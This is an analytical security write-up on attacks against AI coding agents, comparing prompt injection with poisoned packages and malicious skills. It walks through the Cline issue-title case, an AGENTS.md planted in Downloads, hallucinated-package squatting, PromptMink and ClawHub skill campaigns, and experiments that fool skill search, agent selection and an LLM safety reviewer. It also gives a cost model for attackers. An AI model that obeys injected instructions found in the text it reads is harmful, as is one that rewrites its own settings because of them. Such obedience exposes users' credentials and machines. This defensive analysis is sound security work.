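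The token was probably stolen through an issue title, although SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened in Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post. Its title copied the method from Khan's publicly visible test repository. Khan had noticed nightly jobs failing between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested a poisoned cache. In a later statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he confirmed the vulnerability on a copy and did no overt testing on Cline's repository.

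Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, since the payload was harmless and the same account had just probed a test repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. A less restrained intruder could have done much more, because the nightly job also held the credentials for two extension marketplaces, which Cline didn't replace until 9 February. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access in a job that reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. Willison and Bista's rule would have limited an agent reading a stranger's issue to the permissions that stranger had.

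### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, reported that its software had stopped an agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color (Mynavi News, *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026). The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder, not from the source code or its dependencies. The file looked like a set of engineering guidelines and targeted OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

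Nobody knows how the file got there. *Forever* showed that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

According to Help Net Security, Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file unless it trusts the folder, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In more than 90 percent of the researchers' attempts, Codex edited its own settings and installed the package before starting the task they had given it. Most of the attempts used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

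Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. In it, they told the agent to send its requests through a server they controlled, which they presented as a company gateway. Claude complied about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, so the researchers could take over the account without running any code on the machine. They could also use the server to reply in place of the model and tell the agent to run commands.

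These rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests. They are plausible because the harness loads the file as instructions for the project, so the agent has less reason to treat it as a stranger's writing than it has with text on a web page. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, though companies that pay to monitor their agents may not be typical.

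### When text begins a supply-chain attack

The issue title in Khan's test and the file on the customer's computer both contained instructions for the agent to install something. Getting someone to install an unfamiliar package is normally a difficult part of an attack, but here a few lines of text were enough. Once the agent had installed it, the attack no longer depended on the model following instructions.

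The Cline case also shows that one success can be enough to reach many people, since compromising a single agent on a build server could give an attacker a way to publish a release to all of Cline's users. An attacker who needs only one success against a popular project can tolerate hundreds of failures, as long as nobody notices them, while one who gets a single laptop's passwords from each success needs a decent success rate.

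This weakens the claim that a more resistant model does nothing to stop poisoned packages. The claim holds for LiteLLM, where the malicious code arrived under a trusted name through the normal channel. But when an attack starts with text, an agent that ignores the text stops the rest of the attack.

Coding agents often follow malicious instructions in the text they read. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts malicious requests into issue text, including disguised commands to install an attacker's package. The attacks succeeded in 79 percent of 4,176 runs with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The models were older than Opus 5, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate. A developer who assigns an issue to an agent wants it to carry out the request in the issue, so the agent can't treat the text as background. A README, the introductory page of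 a code repository, gives attackers a similar advantage. The Hacker News (2026) reports a test in which an agent ran an attacker's program because the README made it look like part of the task, and Claude Code's warning about untrusted folders never appeared.

Text can put an agent at risk even when its author meant no harm. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes researchers who found install commands in companies' own documentation for packages that didn't exist in the registry. One was in an instruction file from the software vendor Clerk. Clerk wrote the command in good faith, but anyone who registered the missing name could choose what an agent following it would install.

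## Packages and skills that attack through instructions as well as code

If an attacker had registered the missing package name in Clerk's instruction file, the file's text would have led an agent to install the package, and the package's code would then have done the damage without any further action by the agent. A third position is that this combination of instructions and code is becoming normal in attacks on agents, so it is a mistake to treat poisoned components and manipulated reasoning as alternative routes.

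Two changes support that view. Models now choose many of the components, so anyone who can influence a model's choice can influence what runs on the machine. Some components, especially skills, also consist mostly of instructions, so a developer who installs one gives the model a stranger's instructions.

### Package names that models invent

A coding model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, because it generates names by predicting likely text, and a likely name may not belong to a real package. Normally the installation fails. But npm and PyPI give an unused name to whoever registers it first, so an attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names it makes up, and publish malware under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming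 this attack "slopsquatting".

The attack works best when a model invents the same name for many people. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested for this in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security, 2025), using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. About 20 percent of the packages the models recommended were absent from the registries, and *PackMonitor* (2026) puts the number of distinct invented names at 205,474. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43 percent of the invented names they checked appeared in every run. A slopsquatter can therefore find recurring names by querying the model repeatedly, without having to guess how developers will mistype a name as a typosquatter does.

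Those models are now old, and the average covered models with very different rates. Spracklen and colleagues measured about 5 percent for the commercial models and nearly 22 percent for the open ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) runs the same prompts on newer models and concludes that the range has narrowed since the 2024 results but the threat remains.

An agent should do better than a model without tools, since it can look a name up before installing it. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports a test of this. The researchers first gave 100 web-development tasks to models without tools. Most answers contained no invented packages, but a request to combine several unfamiliar libraries could produce two to four. The researchers then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with Cursor connected to three tool servers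 that checked names against live registries. The agents with web search invented about half as many names as the models without tools, and Cursor invented the fewest, though still some.

The tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they don't give a rate for current agents. Ten tasks is also a small sample, and some of the halving may be due to chance, because tasks picked for their worst results tend to give better results when rerun.

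A more basic weakness of a registry check is that it only establishes that a package exists. This prevents failed installations, but once an attacker has registered the invented name, the malicious package passes unless the check also covers who published it and when.

Models can also avoid installing a made-up package when a user names it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a locally run coding model received ten requests that named made-up packages. In one case it tried to install the package under the requested name, in three it switched to a similar name that the researchers also considered suspect, and in six it used real packages instead.

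Agents do much worse with GitHub repositories. A repository's address includes its owner's account name, but people usually remember only the project and ask an agent to "clone librepods", so the agent has to work out the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models invented the owner for 92 percent of recently trending repositories. Anyone could register some of the resulting addresses, and coding assistants such as Cursor and Windsurf ran download commands containing these errors. This probably happens because a model can't have learned the owner of a project that became popular after its training. A better model would have the same gap, so the agent has to search for the address instead of recalling it.

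### How react-codeshift spread

An invented package name becomes more dangerous once somebody includes it in instructions for agents. Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on npm on 14 January 2026, as he explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026). Nobody had ever published a package under that name, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it. The name seems to blend two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

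Eriksen traced all the copies to a single change in October 2025, when a developer added 47 model-written skills to a public collection without any apparent review. At least two contained instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. Other developers then copied the collection. About 100 copies kept the file in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. The 237 repositories therefore all repeat one mistake, and none of them was a major project.

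Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder with about 74 downloads on its first day, which is ordinary because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of such placeholders normally drop to zero after that, but this one had 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but a developer who pasted the command by hand would have left the same record.

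A later model that would never hallucinate the name react-codeshift could still run the package, because an earlier model wrote the name into instructions that the developer has told the agent to use.

### PromptMink

An attacker can also publish a package under a new name and write documentation that makes a model likely to recommend it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that apparently did this. Pezo's employer, ReversingLabs, named the malware PromptMink.

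The attackers published their npm packages in two layers. The outer packages offered functions for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and genuine, but at least one came from the inner layer and stole files that hold keys and settings. When npm removed an inner package, the attackers could republish its code under another name and update the outer package to point to it, so the outer package kept its name and reputation. On 7 October 2025, the day npm removed @hash-validator/v2, they replaced it in the outer package with @validate-sdk/v2, which had the same code and version number.

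ReversingLabs dates the first of these packages to September 2025. By the time of its report on 29 April 2026, it had found 60 packages in more than 300 versions, and the campaign was still going.

Pezo found two projects that had used @solana-launchpad/sdk, one of the outer packages that served as bait. In January 2026 a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for agents, that it had used the package to help create a cryptocurrency token because the package had a function it needed. On 28 February a change to openpaw-graveyard, an automated crypto-trading agent apparently built for a hackathon, added the package. The record of that change lists Claude Opus as co-author. The package brought in @validate-sdk/v2, which gave the attackers a way to reach the wallets of anyone who ran the trading agent. Pezo doesn't document any theft.

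Pezo writes that the evidence "strongly suggest[s]" that Famous Chollima, a North Korean state hacking group, was behind the attack. He cites the servers, the focus on cryptocurrency, and the months of work on a single package. Panther, another security company, blames the same group with high confidence for an overlapping campaign, but it draws partly on ReversingLabs's findings, so the two judgements aren't independent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* (2026) also calls the group APT37 or Reaper, labels that Pezo doesn't use.

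It is less certain that the attackers were targeting agents. Pezo infers it from the number of packages, the boastful README descriptions of how well each package works, and the two known uses. Those descriptions might also persuade a developer in a hurry. Agents' choices are unusually visible, because agents leave co-author lines and forum posts. The record of the February change shows that Claude helped write it, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package.

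Pezo's stronger point is that attackers can test an attack on a coding agent before publishing the package. They can run the same model the agent uses and revise the README until the model recommends the package, whereas they may get only one chance to fool a particular developer.

A prompt-injection filter would have found little in such a README, because it can work by describing the package attractively, without giving the agent orders. Reading the outer package's code wouldn't have exposed the theft either, because the malicious code was in a dependency. From February 2026, the attackers also packed that code into an executable file, which is harder for a model to read than source code.

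### How a skill reaches the model

PromptMink's documentation only had to influence one decision, whether to install the package. A skill's text can go on directing the agent after installation.

Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that in early February anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Users and agents find skills by searching the registry, which compares the search words with each skill's text and may also use download counts. If a skill's name and description fit a task, the agent loads the full text and uses it as guidance. Skill-Inject, a benchmark by David Schmotz and colleagues, measures whether the agent also obeys a harmful line in that text.

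A trip-planning skill might include a step that tells the agent to email copies of the travellers' passports to an archive address. A malware scanner looks for things like known malicious files, suspicious functions and disguised code, and this step contains none of them. It is an English sentence about sending an email, which a travel agent's assistant might do every day. It is an attack only because the address belongs to a stranger, and nothing in the file reveals that. The attacker doesn't need to include any code, because the agent sends the email with the tool its user gave it.

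Skills can also influence which packages an agent chooses. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies an attack in which a malicious skill tries to make the agent pick a particular package that the attacker controls. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) considers a skill whose innocent-looking text makes the agent more likely to invent package names and try to install them. An attacker could then register those names. This attack doesn't change the model, the user's request or the package manager.

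Other skills are written to change how the agent behaves in later sessions. This is one of five techniques that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, saw in OpenClaw skills and lists in *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). In Matsuoka's terms, such a skill leaves the agent with a poisoned harness file or a poisoned memory, which clearing the conversation won't remove.

### Three counts of ClawHub's malicious skills

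ClawHub opened in January 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Koi (2026), a security company, checked every skill on the marketplace and attributed nearly all the malicious ones to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. News reports and papers give three different totals for the malicious skills.

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | 341 | Koi's check of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
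| 5 February | 1,184 | Antiy's search of ClawHub's upload history |
| 16 February | 824 | Koi's updated total, as the marketplace passed 10,700 skills |

Antiy's total is the highest but came before Koi's second, so the totals don't show steady growth. Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including those the site had already removed. After the removals, only 3,498 skills remained on the site. Koi's first count, about 12 percent of the skills then available, is the best snapshot. Its second is under 8 percent, but Koi doesn't say whether all 824 malicious skills were available at the same time.

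These totals are a poor measure of how many people were attacking. By Antiy's count, 12 accounts had uploaded all 1,184 packages, and two of those accounts had uploaded 90 percent. Many of the packages were the same skill under slightly different names.

Koi's breakdown supports the idea that instructions and code have merged. In 338 of the first 341 skills, the malware was a trojan outside the skill itself. The skill's documentation presented it as a required helper program and explained how to get it. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The other three skills contained malicious code themselves. Two hid a backdoor inside a working search function, and one was presented as a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's file of keys to the attacker.

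However, most of this text seems to have been written for people. To follow it, the reader had to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into a terminal. Criminals were using this trick on ordinary web users before OpenClaw existed. An agent with a terminal could have followed the same steps, but neither Koi nor Antiy counts how often one did. ClawHavoc therefore shows that attackers use a skill's instructions to deliver malware, but not that they had to deceive a model.

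ClawHub had grown to nearly 50,000 skills by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a reviewer called ClawScan. Unit 42 (2026) still found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked between February and May.

### Clean copies on skills.sh that later turned malicious

On 6 August 2026, Zenity (2026) announced at the Black Hat security conference that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes in detail one campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attackers imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

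On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the tool's entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven of the project's folders. The skills kept their listings and existing installs, and that day they ranked eighth on the site's trending list.

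The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They sent the agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip wasn't available, so a reviewer who read only those files would have seen nothing wrong. The guide told the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. It also called the attacker's copy of Paperclip the only supported version and warned against the genuine npm package. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent what it found to the attacker.

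The attacker used malicious code as well as instructions. The copied source had contained malicious code since 6 July, and this code ran when Paperclip handled certain requests. On 30 July the attacker added an install script. Two Python packages carried a similar credential stealer. An agent that refused to run the guide's download command but installed the attacker's copy of Paperclip would still have exposed its user. Protecting against only one of these routes would have left the others open, which is the most practical reason to consider them together.

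The same attacker also lasted far longer on the skills registry than on PyPI. Researchers spotted the first malicious PyPI package in under two hours and the second within one. The skills stayed malicious for about three weeks, from 11 July until Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The two cases are only roughly comparable, because the Python packages contained the stealer itself, while the skills contained only English text that led to it. Both packages also recorded downloads until 26 July, so spotting them may not have stopped every installation.

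The skills' install counters eventually totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity cautions that this isn't a number of users, and it also appears inflated. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several showed nearly 300,000 each. People or automated systems were probably installing the whole set at once, which added to every counter. The true number of installations may therefore be nearer 300,000, and a single machine can account for many of those. Nobody knows how many agents went on to open the setup guide.

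The Mir2k account on Hugging Face used the same tactic by publishing clean templates and replacing them days later. A registry that checks a skill only when it first appears will miss the change, and so will a developer who reads the skill before installing it and then lets it update.

### How a listing affects search, choice and review

In the skills.sh campaign, the attacker's copies had to compete with the originals. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, measured how much an attacker could gain in such competition by editing only the text of a skill's SKILL.md file. They collected 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories such as email and travel, and separately tested the effects on search, the agent's choice of skill and the registry's safety review.

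#### Search

Many registries convert the search words and each skill's text into lists of numbers called embeddings, then rank skills by how close the two lists are. Saha and colleagues used a small language model to propose words to add to the end of a skill and kept those that brought it closest to the search term, stopping at 20 tokens, about 1 percent of the file. With OpenAI's embedding model, the edited skill scored higher than the original 86 percent of the time, the best result among three embedding models. With the other two, skills edited for the same model scored higher 45 to 64 percent of the time.

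The edited skills reached the top ten in 80 percent of the OpenAI tests, but about half would have done so by chance, because each competed against the 20 leading skills in its category. A better test is how often they reached the top three, which was 56 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent by chance.

ClawHub's ranking also takes popularity into account, which Saha and colleagues modelled as

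$$S(s,q)=S_{\text{lex}}(s,q)+S_{\text{vec}}(s,q)+0.08\log\bigl(1+\text{downloads}(s)\bigr).$$

Here $S_{\text{lex}}$ measures how well the words of skill $s$ match the search $q$, and $S_{\text{vec}}$ measures how close their embeddings are. An edited skill with an average number of downloads, 579, beat the baseline 74 percent of the time. An edited skill with no downloads won 94 percent of the time against brand-new skills, but only 40 percent an hour later, after the others had begun to collect downloads. If the logarithm is natural, ten downloads add about 0.19 to the score and 579 add about 0.51. Ranking skills this way gives attackers a reason to fake downloads, as the publisher of the false Privacy Filter on Hugging Face apparently did.

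The added words would look odd to a person. One travel skill, for example, ended with a string of loosely related terms about languages, games and country flags. Their oddness matters less if an agent does the searching and nobody reads the file.

#### The agent's choice

In the second experiment, Saha and colleagues added one promotional sentence to a skill's description, such as a claim that the skill was the most advanced of its kind, that security teams trusted it, or that agents should always choose it. They then gave an agent a suitable task and a choice between the original skill and the altered copy, which worked identically. Each of four models, including GPT-5, made 2,000 such choices. On average, the models picked the altered copy 77.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the added sentence had no effect.

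The sentence may not be the only reason the models preferred the altered skill. Saha and colleagues write that they changed only the description, but their printed examples also add "-pro" to the skill's name, and the one full scenario they print lists that skill first. Either could have influenced the models. It is still credible that a model can prefer a skill because of unsupported claims on its listing, and this matches what Pezo suspects about PromptMink's README files. The sentence doesn't ask the agent to do anything harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful instructions would have no reason to refuse it.

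#### The safety review

The third experiment used a local copy of ClawHub's review process, so no malicious skill reached the real marketplace. The process combined a rule-based scanner, a language model that judged the skill's text, and VirusTotal. Saha and colleagues took 47 skills that passed all three checks and wrote two malicious instructions for each, producing 94 malicious skills.

When the researchers wrote the instructions plainly, without disguising them, the process flagged every skill. It classified 68 percent as malicious, which would block them on the ClawHub marketplace, and the other 32 percent or so as suspicious, which would leave them available with a warning.

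Telling the reviewing model to approve the skill hardly helped the attacker, with 36.5 percent of skills escaping blocking. Rewording the instruction to sound like routine office work raised the figure to 74 percent, and presenting it as part of a completion checklist raised it to 66 percent. The worst failure occurred because the process, to save effort, passed only the beginning of a long file to the reviewing model. When the malicious instruction came later in the file, every skill escaped blocking and 87 percent received a clean verdict.

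A registry could fix that last weakness quickly by reviewing whole files. Rewording is harder to deal with, because the reviewer has to decide whether a sensible-sounding step serves the user or someone else. The experiment stops at the registry and doesn't establish how often an agent would carry out the instructions that got through, or how often one skill would succeed at search, selection and review in turn.

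### Malicious tool servers

A tool server can also attack through both routes, by putting instructions in the text the model reads and by running code that misuses the data the agent passes to it.

In September 2025 an npm package called postmark-mcp, which posed as a tool server for the email service Postmark, began secretly sending its author's address a copy of every email that agents sent through it. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, and the new version still delivered the emails. The agents had no sign that anything was wrong, because they were sending only the emails their users had asked for.

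## Which route costs less for each agent compromised

The author of postmark-mcp published working versions of an email tool before using it to copy people's mail. Planting a paragraph on a web page takes far less work, but the attacker then depends on agents reading the paragraph and obeying it. One way to compare the two attacks is to divide the number of compromises each can expect by its cost:

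$$E=\frac{N}{C}$$

Here $N$ is the expected number of compromises, and $C$ is everything the attacker spends, including labour, money and any stolen access that the attack uses up. For text,

$$N_{\text{text}}=n\,q,$$

where $n$ is the number of agent runs that read the text and $q$ is the chance that the agent obeys it with enough authority to do harm. For a poisoned package,

$$N_{\text{package}}=d\,t\,r\,x,$$

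where $d$ is downloads per hour, $t$ is the number of hours the release stays available, $r$ is the share of downloads that are real installations of that release, and $x$ is the chance that the malicious code then runs.

### The agent-framework releases in numbers

Aikido reports about 190,000 downloads a month for Microsoft's agent-framework and an attack window of roughly 45 minutes. Spread evenly over a 30-day month, that is 264 downloads an hour, or about 198 during the attack. If every download were a real installation and the code always ran, the attacker would have compromised about 198 machines. Malicious text that works 1 percent of the time would have to be read by agents about 19,800 times to compromise as many.

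Nearly every number in that calculation depends on an assumption. The first malicious release appeared at 20:35 UTC on a Tuesday, mid-afternoon on the US east coast, so downloads were probably above the monthly average. But the two releases were available for a combined time of only about 39 minutes, which lowers the total from 198 to 172.

Pinned versions make a bigger difference. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest version. If that also holds for agent-framework, only about 89 of the 198 downloads were malicious. Some of those went to mirrors and security scanners, as did most of the first-day downloads of Eriksen's empty react-codeshift package. Build servers also download the same release repeatedly. If half of the 89 went to distinct machines, which is a guess, the attacker reached about 45. The code probably ran on nearly all of them, because it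 started whenever Python did.

Those 45 machines were not necessarily running agents, whereas a successful injection always compromises one. Many people who use agent-framework will also run agents, but a build server can install the toolkit without running any.

The 1 percent for text is only an illustration. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 real injections. Closed commercial models followed the injected text in 0.6 percent of runs, and small open models did so in 4.2 percent. At those rates, matching 198 machines would take 33,000 readings by the closed models or about 4,700 by the small open ones. But many of the injections only asked for things like random numbers or a story, and the models had no tools, so obeying did no harm. The test therefore measured only obedience, while $q$ also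 depends on the agent having authority to run commands. If only one in ten of the agents that read a page has it, the attacker needs ten times as many readings.

### The price of a stolen credential

With 19,800 readings, the text would compromise as many machines as the package, but the two attacks would be equally efficient only if they cost the same. In general, they are equally efficient when

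$$n=\frac{N_{\text{package}}}{q}\times\frac{C_{\text{text}}}{C_{\text{package}}}.$$

If poisoning the package costs 100 times as much as planting the text, 198 readings of the text are enough to match the package's cost per compromised agent. Nobody has published what it cost to get publishing access to agent-framework, so we can't tell from this example which attack would have been more efficient. That missing figure matters more to the comparison than the uncertainty about downloads.

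The effort needed to get publishing access varies greatly. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* reports that attackers got into the npm packages debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer of each, and attributes the attacks to one group with medium confidence. Deceiving a maintainer takes skilled labour, and AWS says some attackers maintain a useful package for weeks or months before exploiting the trust they have built. The LiteLLM attackers needed less effort, since their access apparently came from the Trivy compromise. Whoever stole publishing access at Cline probably needed only to write an issue title.

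Attacking a very popular package can be worth a high cost because the attack can reach many machines. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 595,000 an hour, and npm took up to three hours to remove the malicious versions. If only 1% of the downloads in those three hours each reached a new machine, the attackers would have compromised nearly 18,000 machines. AWS cites Wiz's estimate that the debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

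AWS calls this approach "far more efficient than targeting organizations one at a time." AWS is comparing it with breaking into companies individually, not with prompt injection, which can also reach many victims with one piece of work. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) write in *Batten Down Your Packages* that open-source compromises take much less planning and fewer resources, but their comparison is with older supply-chain attacks such as the one on SolarWinds.

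### Two counts of the LiteLLM downloads

LiteLLM is the only case with enough data to examine the package formula more closely. At its normal rate of 1,700 installs a minute, it would have had about 258,000 installs in the 152 minutes before PyPI quarantined the malicious releases. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46 percent of that. PyPI apparently calculated its estimate of 40 to 50 percent the same way, so the match between the two percentages doesn't test the formula.

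FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes, which it took to be the full length of the attack. If PyPI's longer window is right, that count covers only the first part of the attack, and the rate was about 1,020 downloads a minute in that part and 680 a minute afterwards. Assuming an even rate can evidently put an estimate off by tens of percent, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty about the cost.

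The company's breakdown is also relevant to $x$. About 69 percent of the downloads it counted were of version 1.82.8, which ran the malware every time Python started. Many installations of the other version may never have run the malware.

FutureSearch also found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. The share of actual installs that received one was only about half as large, partly because an application can use a lock file, which records the exact versions to install and overrides the looser ranges that its dependencies allow. An attacker who estimated reach from declared dependencies alone would greatly overestimate the number of victims.

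### When the ranking reverses

The table changes one or two inputs at a time and compares only the numbers of compromises, so a difference in cost would shift every row in proportion.

| Case | Machines compromised through the package | Chance that text works, per reading | Readings needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 198 | 1% | 19,800 |
| More resistant model | 198 | 0.2% | 99,000 |
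| Text that looks like part of the job | 198 | 79% | 251 |
| Release removed after 8 minutes | 35 | 1% | 3,500 |
| Pinned versions and repeat downloads excluded | 45 | 1% | 4,500 |
| All users wait a day before installing | 0 | 1% | Any success is enough |
| Package with LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads | 119,000 | 1% | 11.9 million |

The 0.2 percent rate is for a single attempt on Opus 5, and the 79 percent rate comes from the benchmark that put malicious requests into issues assigned to coding agents. An attacker needs about 400 times as many readings at the lower rate as at the higher one, so no single success rate can represent text attacks. The package row varies just as widely, from zero to 119,000, depending mainly on how popular the package is and how soon somebody notices the attack.

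The waiting rule in the table, called a cooldown, blocks any release younger than a set number of hours or days. A company that lets its agents install only from a private, vetted registry gets a similar result. In either case, a malicious release that researchers find within the hour compromises none of the protected agents, but attacks through text on a web page work as well as before.

When an attacker targets one victim, the package's total downloads hardly matter. If the victim's laptop makes a fresh install of the package once a week, at a random time, the chance that it does so during the 45 minutes when the malicious release is available is about 0.4 percent. A single piece of malicious text with a 1 percent chance of compromising the agent is more likely to succeed, and ten independent attempts would raise the chance to nearly 10 percent. But a build server that makes a fresh install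 every hour would have a 75 percent chance of receiving the malicious release.

An attacker with a particular victim in mind can also choose a supplier that the victim already relies on. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a North Korean group that tricked its way onto a developer's machine at a cryptocurrency company and altered the company's software to target one customer's transactions. The group stole an estimated $1.4 billion. Under the formula, this would count as one compromise. Another group attacked the installers of the program DAEMON Tools, infected users widely, collected information about their machines, and then sent its more capable malware only to the ones of strategic interest.

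The comparison also changes for agents that read public text all day. If capable agents read a documentation page 2,000 times a day and the attacker's text on it works 1 percent of the time, the attacker compromises 20 agents a day and passes 198 in ten days. With 90 days, the attacker would need only about 220 readings a day to reach 198.

Injected text often does stay up that long. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages in October 2025, and 65.8 percent of the pages for which they could get an archived copy from a year earlier already had one then. This overstates how long a new injection lasts, because the sample left out pages whose injections had disappeared by October. Site owners had also put about 78 percent of the injections on their own pages, where they had no reason to delete them. In January 2026, the researchers could no longer find about a third of the injections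 that had been in the body of a page, though some of these might have been hidden from automated browsers. Most were still there after three months, whereas a poisoned package rarely lasts a day.

### From one compromise to the next

Stolen credentials can make a package attack worth more than its own victims. Suppose each poisoned release leads, on average, to $\rho$ further poisoned releases of similar size. As long as $\rho$ is below 1, the expected total is

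$$N(1+\rho+\rho^2+\cdots)=\frac{N}{1-\rho}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0.5 doubles the total, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the chain keeps growing until somebody replaces the stolen credentials. Nobody has measured $\rho$. The path from Trivy to LiteLLM and telnyx shows that $\rho$ isn't always zero, but investigators publish such chains because they are unusual, and a malicious release that led to no others gets little attention.

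Attackers can still sell stolen credentials that don't give them access to another package. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, the group that ran extensive package attacks between February and May 2026 sold stolen data directly or worked with ransomware and extortion gangs. This income lowers the net cost of gaining access. Injected text can also start a chain of compromises, as it probably did at Cline, but most injected agents don't hold a publishing token for a popular program.

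AWS describes a technique that gets around the short window. A package can be harmless when users install it but fetch a script or settings from the attacker's server each time it runs. When the attacker changes what the server sends, every installed copy can turn malicious at once, without a new release. The number of victims then depends on how many copies are in use, not on downloads during one afternoon. However, the attacker has to spend time keeping the package popular until then.

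The main drawback of a supply-chain attack is exposure. Vanderlee and Carrera call open-source compromises "noisy once enabled", because researchers usually find and publicise them much faster than traditional supply-chain attacks. The attacker then loses the publishing access, and investigators may uncover earlier operations too. While studying the attack on axios, a popular npm package, Amazon's researchers noticed a connection to a domain registered in 2025. It led them to a small attack on another package, typo-crypto, in March 2025, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed. They think it was a rehearsal. An attacker who plants text and fails can often rewrite it and try somewhere else, although repeated failures can alert a victim with good monitoring.

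### Frequency in 2025 and 2026

Criminals would presumably use one attack more if it were much more efficient than the other. Reports of poisoned packages have increased. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counted 14 supply-chain campaigns and 111 malicious packages in all of 2025, then 37 campaigns and 497 packages in the first half of 2026.

Other totals depend heavily on how attacks are counted. *The Acceleration* covered 59 campaigns over two years, but Phoenix Security's update a month later, *The acceleration curve*, covered 106. The company probably widened its search, although 47 new campaigns in a month are possible. Malik (2026), in *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, evaluated more than 400 incidents from the first seven months of the year, but that figure can't be compared with either total because it counts incidents rather than campaigns.

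Counts of individual packages are even less stable. Vanderlee and Carrera cite Open Source Security Foundation figures in which malicious packages rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025. But AWS found more than 150,000 packages in a single token-farming campaign, in which people mass-publish packages to collect cryptocurrency rewards. If the foundation's list includes them, that campaign could explain much of the rise, and the rise would then be a poor measure of the danger to anyone installing software.

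Malicious skills increased similarly. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 during the first half of 2026. The later figure is about 0.3 percent of the skills examined. Without the number of skills available in January, we can't tell how much of the growth came from the marketplaces getting bigger. The confirmed rate for models was lower, at five in 3.27 million repositories.

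Khodayari and colleagues made the best count of injections by searching 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They checked the 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. In the main web archive they used, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

Very few of the injections would have compromised an agent. The largest group was meant to make the model produce rubbish, and thousands more were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material or to identify bots. Only 157 were meant to get commands executed, such as ones that delete files or database tables, and 13 were meant to extract information. Nine of those 13 targeted the model's standing instructions, and the other four targeted secrets.

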